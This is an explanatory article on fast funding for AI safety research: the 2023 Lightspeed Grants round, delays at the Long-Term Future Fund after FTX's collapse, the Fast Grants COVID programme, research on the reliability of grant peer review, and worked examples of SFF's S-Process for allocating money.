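# Lightspeed Grants and fast funding rounds for AI safety

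## How AI safety projects were funded before 2023, and why they waited

Lightspeed Grants was a funding round for projects on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and on other threats to humanity's long-term future. Oliver Habryka's nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, held the round in the summer of 2023. Most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Applicants filled in a short form and could expect a quick answer. The round drew about 600 requests and led to $9.62 million in recommended grants. Lightcone did not repeat it under that name.

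Several other programmes have tried to shorten the weeks or months that applicants wait for a funding decision. The delay matters a good deal in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, because many applicants are individuals or very small groups with little to live on in the meantime.

### Who paid

By early 2023, AI safety work outside companies and governments depended on a handful of funders. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* draws on their grant databases for these estimates:

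| Funder | Main source of money | AI safety grants, 2022 | Median grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | about $73M | $265,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, FTX | about $32M (February to August) | no figure |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn | about $7M | $216,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Open Philanthropy and individual donors | about $5M | $23,000 |

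Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and SFF, which usually ran two rounds a year, mostly backed established organisations. People seeking a few months' salary went to the LTFF. The LTFF had close ties to Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of its 2022 money, according to *April 2023*, the fund's report on sixteen months of grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy, and Habryka was one of the fund's managers. A shock to one of these funders was likely to affect the others.

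The field has more funders today. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of 2026 lists at least eleven, the OpenAI Foundation among them.

### The collapse of FTX

The Future Fund (2022) opened in late February 2022 to test new ways of giving away money at scale, mainly an open call for applications and "regranting", in which outsiders get a budget and choose the grants. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly $1 billion, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million across all its areas (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). If the estimates in the table are about right, it supplied more than a quarter of the four funders' AI safety money that year.

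The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), they warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had already committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. According to ABI's (2023) summary of a Reuters report, some university researchers never got the money they had expected, while others tried to pay grants back before anyone could order them to.

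FTX's collapse also affected people who had never applied to the Future Fund. On the day of the resignations, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, announced a pause on most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas, meaning AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism movement. These areas supplied much of the money for AI safety projects. Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that calls for applications would stay open, but staff would leave most new applications unread for now. Urgent requests that looked very strong were an exception, and Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments. It also invited stranded FTX grantees to apply, without guaranteeing them anything.

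Readers of the announcement disagreed about how fast the funder should step in. One argued that the stranded projects were already running and had already passed vetting, so covering their funding gap would be unusually good value and take little staff time. Another replied that the Future Fund had vetted them when money was plentiful, and suggested three-month exit grants for the weaker ones. The second reader had a point, because a funder with a higher standard can use another funder's research into an applicant but still has to make its own decision.

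The pause ended around the turn of the year, so an application that arrived in mid-November could have sat for six weeks before anyone opened it. During the pause, staff ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous eighteen months and used the ranking to set a new funding bar, the quality a project must reach for a funder to think it worth funding. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) reports that about 40% of those grants, by dollars, would have cleared the new bar outright, and about 70% would have cleared it under certain conditions. Total spending was not due to fall, but many more good projects were competing for it.

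### The parts of a wait

Applicants first have to write an application. Habryka (2023), in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, complained after more than five years of grantmaking at the LTFF and SFF that forms tended to be needlessly complicated. The application then waits until an evaluator, the person who ranks or judges applications for the funder, picks it up. The evaluator may question the applicant, call references and ask outside experts for advice before someone makes a decision. At the LTFF in 2023, a single manager examined most applications and a part-time chair then reviewed them, which made the chair a bottleneck for everybody.

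After a fund approves a grant, lawyers check that a charity may pay for the work before the money is sent. A project with no charitable status may also need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and passes on money on its behalf. By the end of the sixteen months, the LTFF had paid $12.16 million of the $13.0 million it had recommended. The unpaid grants included a $220,000 stipend for a year's work by the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, which the fund had approved but not yet paid when it published the report.

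Funders usually quote turnaround time, which is the time from submission to decision. This leaves out the time spent writing the application and the wait for payment after approval, so grantees may be unable to pay their rent even when a funder decides quickly.

Turnaround statistics can also leave out time that people spend waiting to apply. In a funding round, evaluators collect applications until a deadline and then decide on them together. The LTFF worked this way until about 2021, with three rounds a year and around 50 applications in each. Someone who had an idea the day after a deadline waited four months for the next one, and if ideas arrive evenly through the year, the average wait is two months. If applicants submit just before the deadline, the turnaround statistics include none of that wait. The advantages of rounds are that evaluators can compare projects side by side and set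 aside one busy period for the work, and applicants know roughly when to expect an answer.

Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, moved the fund to rolling applications, which people can send at any time. In Bergal (2023), *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she still thinks the change was worthwhile because it brought in good projects that other funders never saw. But it also created a separate deadline for every applicant and required steady weekly hours from managers who had other jobs.

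### A median of 29 days

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. Monthly applications rose from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Most of the fund's managers worked on it for between three and ten hours a week, and its parent organisation, EA Funds, had one full-time employee. Bergal thought the collapse of FTX had made matters worse because more people applied, each decision carried higher stakes, and at least one manager was busy with the aftermath.

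Bergal and colleagues report that the fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, which looks respectable against that background. The mean was 54 days, but Bergal calculated it over the fund's whole history and warned that it was very unstable.

When the mean wait is that far above the median, a minority of applicants have usually waited very long. For example, if eight of ten applicants heard back after 29 days and two after 154, the median would be 29 days and the mean 54, the same as the LTFF's figures. The real waits surely varied more, but at these rates a fund with 90 applications a month would keep 18 people a month waiting five months. That is easily enough to give it a bad reputation, even if most applicants have no complaint.

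The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% excluding desk rejections, which are refusals without a full evaluation. These rates imply that about a quarter of applicants got a desk rejection. If the 29-day median includes these quick refusals, applications that got a full evaluation probably took longer.

Then the LTFF ran short of money. It had already raised its bar at the end of 2022, to a level that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would not have met. By spring 2023 it was spending about $1 million a month, and on 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending. It put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold until it could raise more. Those applicants had already passed evaluation, so a faster evaluator could not have shortened the rest of their wait.

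In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund still took about a month at the median, and two months on average, to answer applicants, according to *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023). Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, called this "obviously very bad" and admitted to putting fundraising ahead of prompt replies, so the lack of money was also slowing responses. A critic in the same discussion noted that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and said that applicants could pass that date, send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was going on. Zhang apologised for the website and accepted much of the other criticism.

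### Why an unknown date hurts

Slow funding decisions do the most harm to people who live on short grants. Someone with a six-month stipend who allows three months for a renewal decision has to apply halfway through, before they have much work to show. If the stipend ends before the decision arrives, they have to live on savings, take another job or give up the project.

A long wait with a known end is easier to bear than a shorter one with no known end. Suppose a researcher's grant runs out on 30 June. If they know the answer will come on 15 June, they can work until then and plan for both outcomes. If the funder says only that replies "usually take about a month", then from the second month on they have to decide on every job offer and lease without knowing when they will hear. The published median doesn't help by then. Among the ten invented applicants, anyone who has heard nothing by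 day 30 will wait another four months, but has no way of knowing that. An early refusal would be kinder, because the applicant could start looking elsewhere.

Habryka thought the delays hurt the field as well as individual applicants. Small experiments are supposed to be easy to try, he argued, but needing a separate application for each one adds weeks or months of uncertainty, and a trial that went well has to stop while its organisers ask for money to continue. A commenter on that announcement asked why anyone should believe a new funder's promise of speed when organisations in effective altruism kept missing their promised response times and seemed to accept the effect on applicants' mental health. Habryka called this "a pretty fair criticism". By then, Bergal had rewritten the LTFF's application form to warn that the fund might miss an applicant's deadline and to tell people to apply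 elsewhere too, though this did not speed up decisions.

### Donor chicken

Some of the delay comes from what Habryka calls "donor-chicken," in which each donor holds off on a project to see whether another will pay for it first.

In 2014, the charity evaluator GiveWell used two imaginary donors to explain why funders might wait for each other, in a passage reproduced on the LessWrong page *Donor coordination*. Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If either learns that the other is going to pay, their best move is to give nothing and spend the money elsewhere. Each therefore has a reason to keep quiet and wait for the other to give. GiveWell preferred that they be honest about their plans and pay half each.

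Neither donor in the story is being selfish, because the money saved goes to another good cause. But the waiting harms the charity, which gets nothing if both donors wait too long. Dividing the funding is also much harder with several funders, hundreds of projects and no agreement about which are good. To handle this, Lightspeed borrowed the S-Process from SFF, a calculation that combines several evaluators' rankings and several funders' budgets into one list of grants.

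Ordinary charities face a version of this in which funders wait out of caution. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) describes foundations that tell charities to innovate and then refuse to be the first to fund anything new. New charities need a first grant to build the track record that funders want to see before giving one.

The LTFF was short of money in 2023. Zhang explained that its managers were holding some grants in the hope of new donations while trying to refer them to other grantmakers, and that both took time. Open Philanthropy, the obvious place to refer them, had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants, according to one of its grantmakers in the same discussion, and no open call for that kind of work. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new funders that had launched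 since the beginning of 2023, including Lightspeed Grants.

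## Fast Grants for COVID research, and what is known about speed in science funding

Fast Grants began in the spring of 2020, three years before Lightspeed Grants, as an attempt to cut the wait for a research grant from months to two days. Its founders were Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University; Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe; and Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley. As the first American lockdowns began, they asked leading scientists about money for COVID research and learned that even prominent virologists were still waiting for permission to spend their existing grants on the new virus. They launched the programme about ten days after having the idea, and described it in a 2021 essay for the venture capital firm a16z, *What we learned doing Fast Grants*.

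### How Fast Grants worked

The founders wanted a form that a scientist could finish in under 30 minutes. Applicants had to be principal investigators, meaning scientists who run their own laboratory or research programme, and had to be working on COVID already. According to the programme's site, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, the project also had to be able to help with the pandemic within six months. Grants ran from $10,000 to $500,000, and reviewers preferred projects that were cheap and would give results soon. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most, but they got 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in all.

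Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, scored the applications using software the team had written for the purpose. At least three people reviewed every funded application, but they did not have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly favoured. Averaging the scores would have put projects that one reviewer loved and another disliked at a disadvantage. The panel sent its recommendations to Emergent Ventures, an existing grant programme at George Mason's Mercatus Center.

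The founders estimate that each reviewer spent 20 to 40 hours reviewing, or 400 to 800 hours in total. With more than 6,000 applications, that is four to eight minutes each, so reviewers cannot have read most of them closely. According to a news story in Nature, *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), at least three reviewers read every application, which would leave less than three minutes per reading. More likely, reviewers gave many applications one quick look and spent the rest of their time on the promising ones. Despite its quick decisions, the programme was selective, funding only about 4% of applications.

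The first call opened on 7 April with a promised turnaround of 48 hours, and the panel made more than 130 grants at that pace. For the second call, on 12 July, the team promised a turnaround of 14 days. It explained on the site that many of the obvious projects were under way by then and that a closer look at each application had become more worthwhile. The team later stopped taking applications until it could raise more money.

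Applicants chose whether the money went to them or to their university, and the team promised to pay as quickly as the university could receive it. They also capped the university's cut for overheads at 10%. One recipient's dates are public. Jonathan Maguire, a professor of paediatrics at the University of Toronto, applied on 6 April, got approval on 16 April and had the money on 20 April, according to Borthwick (2022), in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. Two weeks from application to payment is very quick for science, although the decision itself took ten days rather than two. (The first date also falls a day before the official launch, so one of the records may be slightly off.)

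Recipients only had to send monthly updates for six months, each of which could be a single paragraph, and post their papers as free preprints. They could move the money to any other COVID research if their plans changed. In 2020 the founders raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging about $190,000 each. Besides the reviewers, four people ran the programme, each working a few hours a week, and Mercatus kept less than 3% for its costs.

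The founders say they were trying to spot promising projects quickly "rather than to optimize for perfection or fairness". They had expected scientists at famous universities to find money easily and hoped to help people elsewhere, but a large share of the grants went to the top twenty institutions, even though reviewers did not score an applicant's institution. The Fast Grants site lists Hsu among the recipients, for work on markers of COVID in the body. Its published conditions include no rule on conflicts of interest. Hsu's project may well have deserved the money, but a slower funder would normally have a procedure for a case like this, and a donor might reasonably want to know what Fast Grants did instead.

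### What recipients thought

A year later the founders surveyed the scientists they had funded. The a16z essay reports that 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by "a few months". The essay doesn't give the number of replies, but *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* reports 80 or 81, depending on the question, and gives the first figure as 67%. If the founders wrote to all 260 or so recipients, about 30% replied.

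These answers are weak evidence of what Fast Grants achieved. The respondents were judging a funder that might fund them again, and scientists whose projects had failed had less reason to reply. Respondents also had to guess what would have happened without the money. The founders acknowledge that most recipients might eventually have found funding elsewhere. Fast Grants rejected thousands of applicants, and checking how many of those who narrowly missed out did the work anyway would have provided much better evidence.

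The survey is more useful on matters that scientists know first-hand. 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. These are complaints about ordinary grants, and they support shorter forms and looser conditions more than 48-hour decisions.

Two outsiders whom Nature interviewed were more reserved than the founders. Shahar Avin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, thought the response showed a lot of untapped research potential, but wanted to know whether the projects produced results as good as those from slower funding. The economist Donna Ginther pointed out that public funders are more cautious because they are spending taxpayers' money and can tolerate less failure. The founders themselves wrote that they would not recommend a 48-hour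 turnaround in all circumstances, though they doubted that more time would have changed many of their own decisions.

### What became of the projects

SalivaDirect, a project at Yale, is the clearest success. The team showed that saliva works about as well for COVID tests as a swab from deep in the nose, at a time when swabs and trained staff to take them were scarce. The team had been unable to get timely funding from Yale's School of Public Health, despite the university's endowment of over $30 billion.

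The largest grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University, who co-led the TOGETHER trial, which compared existing drugs with placebo in COVID patients. Borthwick reports that Mills and colleagues published a study in October 2021 in which fluvoxamine, a widely available antidepressant, reduced hospital admissions by up to 30%. Several health authorities, including Ontario's, then added the drug to their guidelines. Mills said that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial, and that getting the money early let the team start recruiting quickly in Brazil.

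Fast Grants also paid for drug trials in the United States, but the results were a big disappointment. Very few of the trials took place, usually because the university ethics boards and safety offices that have to approve research on people kept working at close to their normal pace. A fast funder can shorten only its own part of the delay. More than a year into the pandemic, the founders could count completed American trials for only ten COVID drugs, and the trial that did best was in another country.

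The founders write that Fast Grants did not bring the vaccines forward but probably sped up some important work by about six months. One of their donors, the Audacious Project, had predicted in *Fast Grants*, when it announced its support, that the programme would save as much as six to nine months. If the founders' estimate is right, six months at the height of a pandemic would still be worth far more than $50 million. Nobody can check the estimate properly without knowing what the same scientists would have done without the grants.

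### How fast public funders moved

The founders presented Fast Grants as an answer to slow government agencies, but the agencies differed a lot in speed. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has an emergency scheme called Rapid Response Research, or RAPID. Congress allows NSF staff to approve these grants without outside reviewers, up to about $200,000 for a year. The money usually arrives in less than a month, compared with nine to twelve months of review for a typical federal science grant, according to the think tank IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023).

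NSF had funded 435 COVID grants worth $61.3 million by mid-May 2020, according to its *COVID-19 Response Funding Update* (2020). That was more grants than Fast Grants made in the whole year, though NSF had funded almost no pandemic research before. Over the 2020 fiscal year, NSF received 957 RAPID proposals and funded 869 of them, or 91%, according to Iacono and Rissi (2021) in *Merit Review Digest*. It funded 28% of all competitive proposals. Scientists probably consult NSF staff before writing a RAPID proposal, and only those with a good chance submit one. If so, much of the selection happens before the measured review time begins.

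The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had far more money and moved later. Congress requires it to use outside reviewers for most of its grants. Its monthly COVID grants peaked in September 2020, compared with May at NSF. *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (2021), a study of 1,108 NIH grants, found an average of 151 days between the announcement of a funding opportunity and the notice of an award. That includes the weeks scientists spent writing their applications, so it overstates NIH's turnaround time.

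But outside review can be faster. Panels of outside experts, many from industry, reviewed applications for NIH's RADx-Tech programme, which aimed to increase the supply of COVID tests. Successful applicants waited 35 days on average for their money. IFP adds that some of these experts worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay, which NIH would struggle to ask in a normal year.

Britain's Medical Research Council helped run a similar emergency scheme. In its first two calls, panels met 18 and 19 days after the deadlines. From the end of March 2020 it switched to rolling applications and weekly panels, with a target of ten days from submission to decision. It received about 650 applications in three months and made 52 awards. The council's own staff are less positive about the scheme than the founders of Fast Grants are about theirs. In *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*, Chinnery,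 Pearce and colleagues (2021) write that the short form may have encouraged weaker applications, and that some researchers adapted their existing work to fit the call so they could get money quickly. The panels funded only about a tenth of the applications, although they had money left for more. Some reviewers grew tired and dissatisfied.

| Scheme | Reported time | What it measures | Share funded |
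| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast Grants, first call | 48 hours (promise) | Application to decision | about 4% over the whole programme |
| Fast Grants, second call | 14 days (promise) | Application to decision | as above |
| UK rolling call | 10 days (target) | Application to decision | about 10% |
| NSF RAPID | usually under a month | Application to funding | 91% |
| NIH RADx-Tech | 35 days (average) | Application to funding, successful applicants only | no figure |
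| NIH COVID grants | 151 days (average) | Announcement to award notice | no figure |

Some figures in the table are promises or targets rather than results, and the periods start and stop at different points. Still, the table shows that large public bodies could decide within weeks in an emergency, with or without outside reviewers. They needed either legal permission to skip steps or reviewers who would drop their other work.

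### Whether more review picks better projects

Two reviewers who read the same application mostly don't agree about it. This weakens the usual defence of slow funding, that careful review chooses better projects, because if that were true, reviewers should at least tend to agree.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), comes from Norway and covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four funders between 2013 and 2024. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from who reviewed them. A reliability of 1 would mean that every reviewer gave an application the same score, and 0 would mean that the scores had nothing to do with the application. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder.

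Averaging several reviews helps because the quirks of different reviewers partly cancel out. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). At the Research Council of Norway, by far the largest of the four funders, *r* was 0.23. The average of three reviews would then have a reliability of 0.47, and the funder would need eleven to pass 0.75, which researchers commonly treat as "good". The four funders needed between 8 and 14 reviews per application to reach that level, but averaged between 3 and 5. Adding a fourth or fifth reviewer therefore improves a funder's decision, but a different set of reviewers might still easily have reversed it.

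The Norwegian study also found that reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Specialists in the application's field disagreed about 15% more, contrary to what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that experts notice more of the issues on which informed people differ. More effort therefore seems to help a little, but finding the ideal expert may not make the decision any more consistent.

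Reviewers might still be good at rejecting bad applications, which would support a quick first cut followed by slower review of the rest. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund the weaker applications 81 to 82% of the time, but agreed on the top-scoring ones only 33 to 35% of the time. This gap is partly what chance would produce, since two people who each approved one application in five at random would agree with 80% of each other's rejections and 20% of each other's approvals. The reviewers did better than that on the best applications, but perhaps not on the worst.

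Even when reviewers agree, they could be wrong. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes an earlier literature review that called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

Some evidence favours careful review. In the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and networks, usually three experts assess each proposal and then meet to agree on a score. The experts' assessments were already similar before they met, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, perhaps partly because so many of the proposals were good. A study of European Research Council grants by Havari and co-authors found that winning one improved scientists' later output in several fields, and the benefit seemed to come from the applicants whom reviewers had ranked highest. The study did not find the same benefit among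 applicants close to the cut-off. The reviewers' rankings were apparently much less informative there, where funders have to decide whom to fund, than at the top.

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) also found that scientists who won funding at the first attempt tended to have higher citation rates. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* presents this as a sign that better research is more likely to win. That is plausible, but well-cited scientists may also win because reviewers recognise their names.

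This evidence is about the number of readers and the effort they put in. It is of little use for judging the effect of calendar time, which is what applicants complain about. Reading an application closely takes hours, and eleven people can each do it in the same week. A fund that shortens its queue, as the Long-Term Future Fund needed to, loses no accuracy. Speed worsens judgement only when the funder saves time by reading less or asking fewer people.

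### What applications cost

Short forms are easier to defend than short reviews because applicants do most of the work in a grant competition. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed 12,617 applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils, and 11% replied. The median applicant spent 15 working days on an application, and the median lead applicant spent 25. Counting everybody's time, an application cost about 3% of the sum requested. Since only 23% of applications succeeded, the cost of all applications came to 13% of the money awarded, and applicants bore 89% of that cost.

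These numbers are rough because so few people replied, and those who resent the process may have been more likely to reply. But other surveys had similar findings. *Can't We Do Better?* cites an Australian survey in which a new proposal to the national medical research council took 38 days to prepare, and an American one in which the time spent writing a proposal was unrelated to whether it was funded.

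An Australian centre for health services research tried a lighter process in four funding rounds in 2012 and 2013. According to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, applicants spent an average of about seven days on their short proposals and heard back in six to eight weeks. The grants were small, with median budgets of AU$60,000 to AU$75,000, so seven days was still a fair amount of work for the money.

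Fast Grants saved applicants far more time. At half an hour each, its 6,000 applications took scientists about 3,000 hours. At the British median of 15 days, the same number would have taken 90,000 working days, or roughly 400 years of full-time work, although scientists would not have written 6,000 applications of that length for 260 grants. A short form moves some of the burden from applicants to the funder, since more people apply and someone has to sort through the applications, as happened with the British emergency call.

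Writing a long application can also help the applicant. In the survey by Pollitt and colleagues, 85% of applicants said writing one had helped them find new collaborators, and 80% said it had sharpened their thinking. Someone with a half-formed plan may gain more from this than a professor who has written dozens of proposals. But the funder could keep much of this benefit by asking only promising applicants for a longer plan, as several respondents suggested.

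### Setting delay against error

How much a delay matters depends on what the money is for. IFP argues that in a normal year it matters little to science if a grant arrives a month later, but that speeding up vaccine research by a month during the pandemic could have saved tens of thousands of lives. It also argues that a few big successes account for most of what a funder achieves in a crisis, so avoiding poor projects matters less than getting money to the good ones early.

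Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a funder can pay for ten projects, and a good project that starts today is worth 100 points while a weak one is worth nothing. If the funder decides at once, six of the ten are good, for a total of 600 points. If it takes three more months to review, seven are good, but each is worth less than 100 points because it starts late.

The slow funder comes out ahead only if seven late projects are worth more than six prompt ones. That requires the delay to cost each project less than one-seventh of its value, or about 14%. Suppose that value drains away evenly over time:

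| A project becomes worthless after a delay of | Value lost in three months | Decide now | Review for three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 25% | 600 | 525 |
| 21 months | 14% | 600 | 600 |
| 10 years | 2.5% | 600 | 683 |

A COVID test belongs in the top row, and a study of basic cell biology belongs in the bottom row. If review always yields one extra good project in ten, whether it is worth the delay depends only on how fast the work loses its value.

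That gain is a guess, and it may be too generous given how unreliable reviewers are. If three months of review turned up one extra good project in every fifty grants, a loss of just over 3% would cancel the benefit. If one of the seven good applicants takes another job while waiting and the funder cannot replace them, review has gained nothing, and the remaining six projects start three months late. This risk is small for a salaried professor but significant for someone living on a six-month stipend.

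The example also assumes that a weak project does no harm beyond wasting money. If each weak project instead did as much harm as a good one does good, and delay did not reduce that harm, the six good and four weak projects would total 200 points. With three months of review, the total would be 400 points minus the loss from delay, so review would be worthwhile unless each good project lost more than two-sevenths of its value, about 29%. A funder therefore has a much stronger reason to be slow in a field where a bad project can do real damage. IFP's argument would apply in such a field only if the funder could quickly recognise the dangerous projects.

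### What AI safety lacked in 2023

Several features of COVID research made quick decisions safer than they would be elsewhere. The first was that most applicants had established reputations. The rules required them to be scientists who ran a laboratory or research programme at an academic institution, so other people had usually spent years checking their work already. The founders made exceptions, but one was for Addgene, a well-known nonprofit that supplies laboratories with reagents. Mills attributed the programme's success to backing people with a record of high productivity. Four to eight minutes is a short time to judge a scientist, but it may be enough to recognise that an application to study a coronavirus comes from a leading laboratory in that field.

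AI safety had some applicants like this in 2023, at universities and established nonprofits. But many of the people who most needed quick money were individuals seeking a few months' salary, often to try a kind of work they had not done before. An evaluator who had never met them might need to ask them questions or call their references, and both take days. Because the field was small, evaluators were more likely to know the applicant or somebody who did. That speeds up decisions about people inside the network but does little for newcomers, and it creates more conflicts of interest.

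COVID researchers also had laboratories that were already equipped and staffed, and their universities had offices that could receive a grant within days. Fast Grants could therefore promise quick payment with almost no staff of its own. In AI safety, an independent researcher might have no employer and a new project might first have to find a fiscal sponsor, and a faster decision would not have helped with either problem.

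COVID was also an emergency that needed no explanation, and donors gave Fast Grants seven-figure sums without ever speaking to the founders. Reviewers could ask whether a project might help within six months, and a trial could count hospital admissions to find out whether it had. People who worked on AI safety disagreed about how many years they had and which kinds of research would reduce the danger. Some worried that certain projects would increase it by helping AI companies build more powerful systems. A reviewer with a few minutes per application could not settle these questions. Many applicants in the field could not wait long for a decision, which is a good reason to answer quickly but does not help an evaluator choose among them.

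## The allocation method and instant grants that Lightspeed took from SFF

Lightspeed Grants used two methods that Habryka had helped SFF build. It used the S-Process to compare hundreds of requests and speculation grants to give urgent applicants a quick answer. A speculation grant lets one person with a preset budget approve a project without waiting for the round.

### The S-Process before Lightspeed

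An early version of the method appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). Six evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, advised two funders, Jaan Tallinn and SFF. Habryka and Andrew Critch, who now helps run SFF, were among the six. The "S" stands for simulation, because the evaluators and funders used a spreadsheet to simulate many ways of dividing the money before settling on one. The published grants total about $2 million.

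By late 2021 SFF was allocating $9.6 million in a round. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of that round's evaluators, described four meetings of several hours each, further talks with other evaluators and with applicants, and many hours of reading, but still thought the evaluators had far too little time. Usually at most one person looked into each organisation, and some six- and seven-figure grants had very little research behind them.

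In the second half of 2023, SFF held a round at the same time as Lightspeed's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes much the same procedure. Evaluators enter what they think each application is worth, and the software simulates the resulting grants. The evaluators vote on discussion topics, debate them, and revise their numbers until the end of the last meeting. Funders enter how much they want to defer to each evaluator. Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that software from this line of work had helped distribute more than $100 million through SFF and Lightspeed.

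### What an evaluator enters

For every project, an evaluator draws up a marginal value function. This is a curve that gives the value of one more dollar to the project at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes down, because a project spends its first dollars on what it needs most. Suppose an evaluator gives these values to two projects:

| Money the project receives | Value of each dollar to project P | Value of each dollar to project Q |
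| --- | --- | --- |
| First $20,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Next $20,000 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Next $20,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With $20,000, the evaluator gives it all to P. With $60,000, the evaluator gives $20,000 to P and $40,000 to Q, because Q's second block of money does more good than P's second. The next $20,000 goes to P, and the $20,000 after that to Q. The table therefore gives an order of spending for any budget up to $120,000, which is useful because evaluators don't know in advance how much money they will control.

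In 2021, evaluators set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the line between them bends. Mowshowitz noticed that this rewarded applicants for asking for more. If the line is straight and the evaluator's money runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, every project gets half of the most it could use. An organisation that needs $200,000 then gets $100,000, but it gets the full $200,000 if it persuades the evaluator that it could find some use for $400,000. Evaluators could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they corrected too little.

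The curves also fit some small projects badly. SFF's software does not let a curve rise, so an evaluator cannot record that $10,000 is useless to a researcher who needs $50,000 to leave a job. Whoever runs the round has to notice such cases and fix them by hand.

### How the method splits the cost

When several evaluators want to fund the same project, somebody has to decide whose money pays for it. Habryka's launch post for Lightspeed set out a procedure with four steps:

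1. Work out what each evaluator would fund with their own budget if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have put money into the same part of a project's budget, give each of them a partial refund, so that they share the cost equally.
3. Let each evaluator spend the refund on whatever they would fund next, again ignoring the others.
4. Repeat until the refunds are zero or very small.

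If four evaluators each give a project the same $1,000, each gets $750 back and pays $250. In general, when *n* evaluators cover the same dollar, each pays 1/*n* of it.

Suppose evaluators A and B have $100,000 each. Both rank project X first and think it can use up to $60,000. After that, A wants to fund Y and B wants to fund Z, each up to $80,000.

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | $60,000 | $40,000 | – |
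| B alone | $60,000 | – | $40,000 |
| A after the refund | $30,000 | $70,000 | – |
| B after the refund | $30,000 | – | $70,000 |
| **Final grant** | **$60,000** | **$70,000** | **$70,000** |

On the first pass X has offers of $120,000, twice what it can use. A and B each take back $30,000 and spend it on their second choice. The offers no longer overlap, so the calculation stops.

The calculation takes more passes if A prefers Y to X. A then gives Y $80,000 and has $20,000 left for X, while B still gives $60,000 to X and $40,000 to Z. The overlap on X is $20,000, so each gets $10,000 back. B spends its refund on Z. A's next choice is still X, so A puts its refund there, which creates another overlap and refunds each of them $5,000, then $2,500, and so on. A and B each get back $20,000 in total, and the final grants are $60,000 for X, $80,000 for Y and $60,000 for Z.

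SFF's 2023 round used a different rule, in which the evaluators take turns. Each gives a small amount ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever project they think can make best use of it, taking into account what others have already given, until the money runs out. When A and B both rank X first, this produces the same grants as Lightspeed's rule. But when A prefers Y, B funds X alone while A is still funding Y. X needs nothing more by the time A would have turned to it, so A has $20,000 to spend further down the list and Z gets only $40,000. When evaluators take turns, the one keenest on a project pays for it, whereas refunds spread the cost over everyone whose own budget would have reached it. Lightcone Commons, Lightcone's 2026 platform, has a revised rule for splitting costs.

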